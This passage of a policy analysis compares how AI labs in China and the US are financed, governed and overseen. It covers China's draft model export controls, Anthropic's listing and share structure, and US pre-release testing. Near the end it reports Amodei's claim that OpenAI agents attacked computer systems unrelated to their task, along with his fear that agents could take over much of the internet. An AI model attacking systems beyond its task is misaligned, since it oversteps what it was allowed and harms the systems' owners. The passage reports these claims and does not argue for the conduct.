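On October 22, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing for use abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). If the report is correct, both companies registered within six days of the announcement.

The report did not name the models. None of DeepSeek's models had more than 2 trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of the top-ten test or another entry on the list, or to be safe. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market. The case is good evidence that Beijing wanted to reassure developers, but two successes chosen by state media cannot show how officials would handle a release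 they disliked.

### Security, ownership and the lawyers' objections

The ministry's main stated reason is security. It says criminals or other hostile groups could attack power grids, defence companies or government systems with tools for writing malicious code, and that AI must remain under human control. It calls the revision routine, says it is not aimed at any country, and notes that other major economies also restrict such technology. It still wants to encourage open-source work, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

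*China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the same state newspaper, adds an economic motive. It argues that American limits on investment led some US funds to demand that the Chinese companies they backed leave China. Its example is a maker of AI video software that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors also sees the draft as more than routine maintenance. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it targets industries in which China has a growing edge.

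The security explanation fits the ban on malicious-code tools well, but it fits the tests for large models less well. A high rank for use or efficient training is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and an automatic licence for open weights would let anyone in the world download the model. These tests make more sense as a way to keep valuable companies and unpublished methods in China. The leadership may find the two aims hard to separate, since Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

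Lawyers mostly object to the uncertainty. Akin points out that companies already have to register exports, although the lists of technologies and activities aren't settled. A change of actual control also triggers registration, and National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) includes minority investments among the open questions. A foreign fund with a small stake may be able to veto important decisions, and the company would have to guess whether officials regard that as control.

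The ministry replies that most entries have specific technical thresholds and that it will remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. That is a fair answer for the compute and size tests, but it does not help a company work out whether its model is in the top ten of some ranking.

### Chips and colleagues abroad

The draft does not limit what a laboratory may train in China, so Moonshot or DeepSeek could build a larger model without asking the commerce ministry. It matters more to a laboratory that trains on rented chips abroad, which has to send its code, and often checkpoints, out of the country. The ministry promises automatic licences for data centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, and for joint research that uses foreign resources. It is unclear whether an ordinary rental from a foreign data centre would qualify.

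American rules are probably the bigger obstacle, because Chinese paperwork makes little difference to a laboratory that cannot rent enough chips. In mid-November the US Commerce Department began requiring permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. If each chip were five times as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of its top speed, 330 of them would need about 170 days to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

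The proposal could slow researchers' work with foreign colleagues. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases and to code shared within a corporate group. If so, an engineer in Beijing might need clearance to send a model checkpoint to their company's Singapore office. The delay would be short if the automatic licence works as promised, but if officials question such transfers, researchers may stop sharing unfinished work with people abroad.

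The proposal could also make it harder to publish papers. The draft exempts methods that are already public, and the ministry's examples of automatic licences include open-source releases but not the first publication of a paper. Officials may well intend to treat papers the same way as open-source releases. If they don't, the rule could also hurt research inside China, because Chinese laboratories build on one another's published methods and cannot put a paper online for readers in China alone.

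### The future of open weights

Companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, since weights that are already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk expects some companies to rush their releases. An early release could mean less testing, but it would not speed up the underlying research.

Companies could also try to avoid the licence by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters. This would hold back research if a larger model would have been better. The top-ten test makes this approach less useful, because a model good enough to attract foreign customers is likely to rank highly on at least one measure. Its developer could therefore limit the model's size and still need the licence.

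Keeping the weights private is a simpler way to avoid the licence. A company can sell access to a model of any size through its own servers in China, while an open release above the thresholds requires a filing. The draft therefore gives developers a small incentive to keep their models closed, even though the ministry says it supports open ones. That incentive would be much stronger if licences stopped being automatic. An official with doubts about a model would then have good reason to delay its open release, which is hard to reverse.

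Fewer open releases would first affect users outside China. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on their own computers and adapt them to their needs. The Chinese laboratories would also lose some of the help they get from outside developers, who can find faults, adapt a model to other chips and publish improvements that its maker can use for free. ChinaTalk also credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust and users abroad. Nobody has measured how much outside developers' work adds to the next model. It probably matters most to small laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which cannot hire enough engineers to do it all themselves.

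The Straits Times expects the restrictions to hamper development because laboratories are training ever larger models. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the threshold. But the draft would let Alibaba train them, launch them in China and sell access to them abroad without an export licence, as long as the weights stay in China. The company already does not release the weights of some of its best models, so it could easily withhold these too.

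## The American laboratories: private capital and lighter oversight

Like Zhipu and Moonshot, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to pay for their research. They have raised many times more money, and their managers have kept control. American federal law does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the White House began to limit who could use some of the newest models.

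### How Anthropic and OpenAI pay for research

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They launched the Claude chatbot in early 2023, so investors had backed the laboratory for about two years before it had a major product to sell.

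Anthropic's revenue then rose to $4.59 billion in 2025, about 12 times the 2024 figure, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The company filed to list on the stock market in October 2026. A week later it added its third-quarter results, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* summarises.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
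| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Net loss | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

The net losces come mostly from the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares, much the same accounting effect that enlarged MiniMax's loss. The operating loss is a better measure of how the business is performing. Anthropic had run short of computing capacity and bought $5 billion of it on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations also contributed to the operating loss.

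Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. That is roughly 40 times what Zhipu spent on research and development in all of 2025. Much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, so the gap in research spending is smaller, but even a tenth of the total would be about four times what Zhipu spent.

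Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, almost all on computing. It owes the largest sums to the chip designer Broadcom ($161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX's AI unit (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, which Anthropic can easily pay. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing on November 19 and a private sale of shares brought in about $105 billion more.

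Google and Nvidia were among the buyers in the private sale. Both supply AI companies with chips or computing power, so some of the money they invest can return to them as sales. The arrangement helps a laboratory get chips early, but if the laboratory failed, a supplier could lose both its investment and a large customer.

OpenAI made even larger plans before it was profitable. By December 2025 it had raised $58 billion from investors including Microsoft, SoftBank and Nvidia, and had committed to $1.4 trillion of cloud computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. It forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three quarters of its expected revenue that year. The forecast may be out of date, because sales have since grown quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that by October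 OpenAI was telling investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. It was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and could list in 2027.

### Control without ownership

Anthropic's new shareholders cannot control the company. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that it has five classes of shares and sold only one to the public. The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that another class, meant mainly for business partners, carries no general votes. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive.

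The arrangement should outlast the founders. Once most of them have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once commonly used such staggered terms to prevent hostile takeovers. OpenAI's safeguard is a non-profit foundation that appoints the commercial company's directors under its October 2025 restructuring.

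Liang Wenfeng also firmly controls DeepSeek, but he does so because he owns most of the company. Anthropic's seven founders together own only about 10% of theirs. American investors were willing to supply nearly all the capital and still leave them a majority of the general votes.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make new systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep, since shareholders cannot replace them for missing a sales target. But the company must pay its suppliers even if it delays a model, which gives it a strong reason to keep sales growing. Unlike many Chinese redemption clauses, its supply contracts put the risk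 on the company rather than its founders.

### Comparing investment in the two countries

American AI start-ups raise roughly ten times as much private money as Chinese ones. Stanford HAI's AI Index counted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China. The Chinese figure is close to PitchBook's estimate. These figures leave out what companies such as Alibaba and Microsoft spend from their own earnings, and may miss some Chinese state money. Adding the state money would not close the gap, because Chinese government venture funds invested an average of only about $8 billion a year in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, even on a much broader definition of AI.

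The difference is smaller among large companies. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Those plans average about $41 billion per company each quarter, and the companies have since raised them. Alibaba and Tencent averaged about $9 billion each in one quarter of the year. The American companies therefore each spend four or five times as much, though some of their spending may have little to do with AI.

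American technology companies can also raise money more cheaply because investors value their shares more highly. In January 2026, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than the carmaker Tesla alone, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* by the Washington think tank CSIS. A company with highly valued shares can pay researchers in stock and issue fewer new shares to buy the same number of chips.

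### What public research contributes

Universities led AI research a decade ago but can no longer afford to train frontier models. Companies now own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, has about $9 billion a year for all its fields, half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in nine months.

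Chan describes federal support for computing as fragmented. The science foundation's ACCESS programme gives researchers time on shared machines, but Chan wants a more comprehensive programme. Congress largely rejected deep cuts to the 2026 science budget (Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). The Energy Department's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers but use them mainly for nuclear weapons and scientific research. They have turned to companies for language models, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

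Federal agencies test finished models, and public institutions still train many of the people the companies hire. These institutions can also pursue ideas that may take many years to produce results, and Chan considers private laboratories weak at such work. But companies have become more secretive about their newest methods, so academics have less to build on. A university researcher who wants to study the internal workings of a strong model often has to use a Chinese open-weight one.

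Companies build the best models in both the United States and China, so the two countries are more alike in this respect than their political systems suggest. The Chinese state once went further into model building with the Beijing academy's WuDao, and no American public laboratory is known to have tried anything comparable.

### What a company must do before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the final order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Five companies already had voluntary testing agreements with CAISI,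 the government centre that evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI wanted the tests to be compulsory, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

Events that month cast doubt on whether the oversight was voluntary. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26 the government let a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 in all (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). By mid-July the evaluator Arena was comparing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with Kimi K3, so the restrictions on the two American models probably lasted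 only weeks.

In July two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By early August the White House had finished its framework for testing models but kept it confidential. Companies do not have to say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before British officials do (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

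In September the White House publicly chose a lighter approach. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a review by board members by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

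The binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State rules mainly require companies to write and publish plans for managing severe risks, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus. A bipartisan federal draft in June would have overridden state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). By December, the three main federal proposals left stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

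| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June | In force, voluntary | Up to 30 days of government access before release |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits |
| State frontier laws | Enacted in three states | Mainly published safety plans |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent evaluations, no binding federal safety standards |
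| MONITOR Act | Bill | Federal approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal or public use |

All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current practice official. The SAFE AI Act would have the most direct effect on research, because it covers models that a company uses only internally and would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would start only after 18 months.

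American oversight is formally lighter than China's, but the practical difference for a new frontier model is now small. A Chinese developer usually completes the full filing only once for each family of models, while an American developer may face a shorter review of each major model, under secret standards. Representative Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, described the June decisions as "No law. No process. No oversight." American companies can at least go to court, as Anthropic did when it sued the Defense Department after being labelled a supply chain risk.

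Neither country's reviews have stopped laboratories from training models. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. A model the government keeps off the market could therefore still help the company build the next one, unless a law like the SAFE AI Act restricted internal use.

### Researchers, pay and headcount

Most Chinese-origin researchers who were established in the United States have stayed there. Qian cites a study of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 still did in 2025, a net loss of about 2% a year. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

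The study covers only part of the flow, because it followed people who already had American jobs. It excludes students who went home straight after their degrees and people who never left China. A few returnees can also matter a great deal, such as Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, who became Tencent's chief AI scientist.

American laboratories also attract people by offering roughly eight times the pay and more chips for experiments. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, after growing by roughly 170% in a year. DeepSeek has a small fraction of that number, which leaves it with far fewer people to pursue ideas in parallel. Anthropic's total includes many people who sell and support its products, so comparing headcounts exaggerates the relative efficiency of DeepSeek's research.

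### Bold America, cautious China?

American investors accept larger losses than Chinese ones, but they have put most of the money into one approach. CSIS warns that the United States is increasingly geared towards building ever larger models, which need advanced chips and enormous data centres. It calculates that, excluding investment in information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. If larger models stopped improving, the laboratories and their suppliers would both suffer.

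Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, uses "retained option value" to mean that a workable alternative survives after an institution commits itself to a technology. China's public funding of embodied and brain-inspired AI preserves some alternatives, although none has yet produced a rival to large language models. American companies could in principle use their data centres for other kinds of AI, but Anthropic must pay for its computing power even if it no longer needs that much.

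American funding also depends on the stock market. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing. In early October some prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion, but by November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Anthropic still raised a record sum. An American laboratory that tries to list after a deeper fall may raise too little and run short of money, a risk that Chinese start-ups with redemption clauses also face.

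The large Chinese companies also take risks. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, and no venture fund can demand that money back. The start-ups take technical risks too. Chan credits Moonshot with a new attention method that handles very long texts with much less computation, and argues that scarce computing power has made such work central to Chinese research. American laboratories can more easily improve a model by adding chips, so they have less need to take a risk on an unfamiliar design.

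Competition can also shorten American laboratories' time horizons, even when no investor invokes a contract. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". The company paused work on health agents and other projects so that it could focus on improving ChatGPT.

The contrast with China is strongest for independent start-ups, where American founders have far more money and face less personal risk. It is much weaker for large companies and hardly applies to the choice of research problems.

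### Whether China rules out an American slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that laboratories should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

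He proposes three steps. First, each laboratory would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Competition with China limits the second step. Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants stricter chip controls and measures against distillation to make the lead as large as possible.

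A simple calculation shows what a lead is worth. Suppose both countries normally progress at speed v, the United States is L months ahead, and its laboratories slow to speed s while China's do not. China catches up after T months:

T = L × v / (v − s)

If American laboratories have a six-month lead and slow to half speed, China catches up in 12 months. The American laboratories make six months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown gains six months for safety work. A complete stop would also gain six months, because China would catch up in six. No matter how much the laboratories slow down, the time they gain before China catches up equals their lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than most estimates of the lead in 2026.

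Qian objects that nobody in Washington can say how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people there, they seemed to think a larger lead was always better, which would mean there is never a time to slow down. She also argues that Americans overestimate China's other advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but almost two thirds of what it consumes goes to industry. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western material. Anthropic has written that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence, and statements like this sustain the anxiety.

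Her evidence is persuasive against the idea that China would suddenly leap ahead during a short slowdown, but it does not show that a six-month lead would survive a long one. Amodei explains why the lead matters but does not say how large it must be for slowing down to be safe. His company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which does not make his argument wrong but is a reason to want a specific figure from him.

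The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories would maintain their pace. If they depend heavily on distilling American models, a slowdown in American laboratories would leave them fewer improvements to copy and slow them down too, which would give safety researchers more time. If AI increasingly builds better AI, the gap could widen or narrow much faster than the formula suggests.

Neither government accepted the proposal. On September 14, Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Straits Times reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Amodei's request for tighter chip controls makes the third step harder, because he wants China to join a slowdown while the United States tries to widen its lead.
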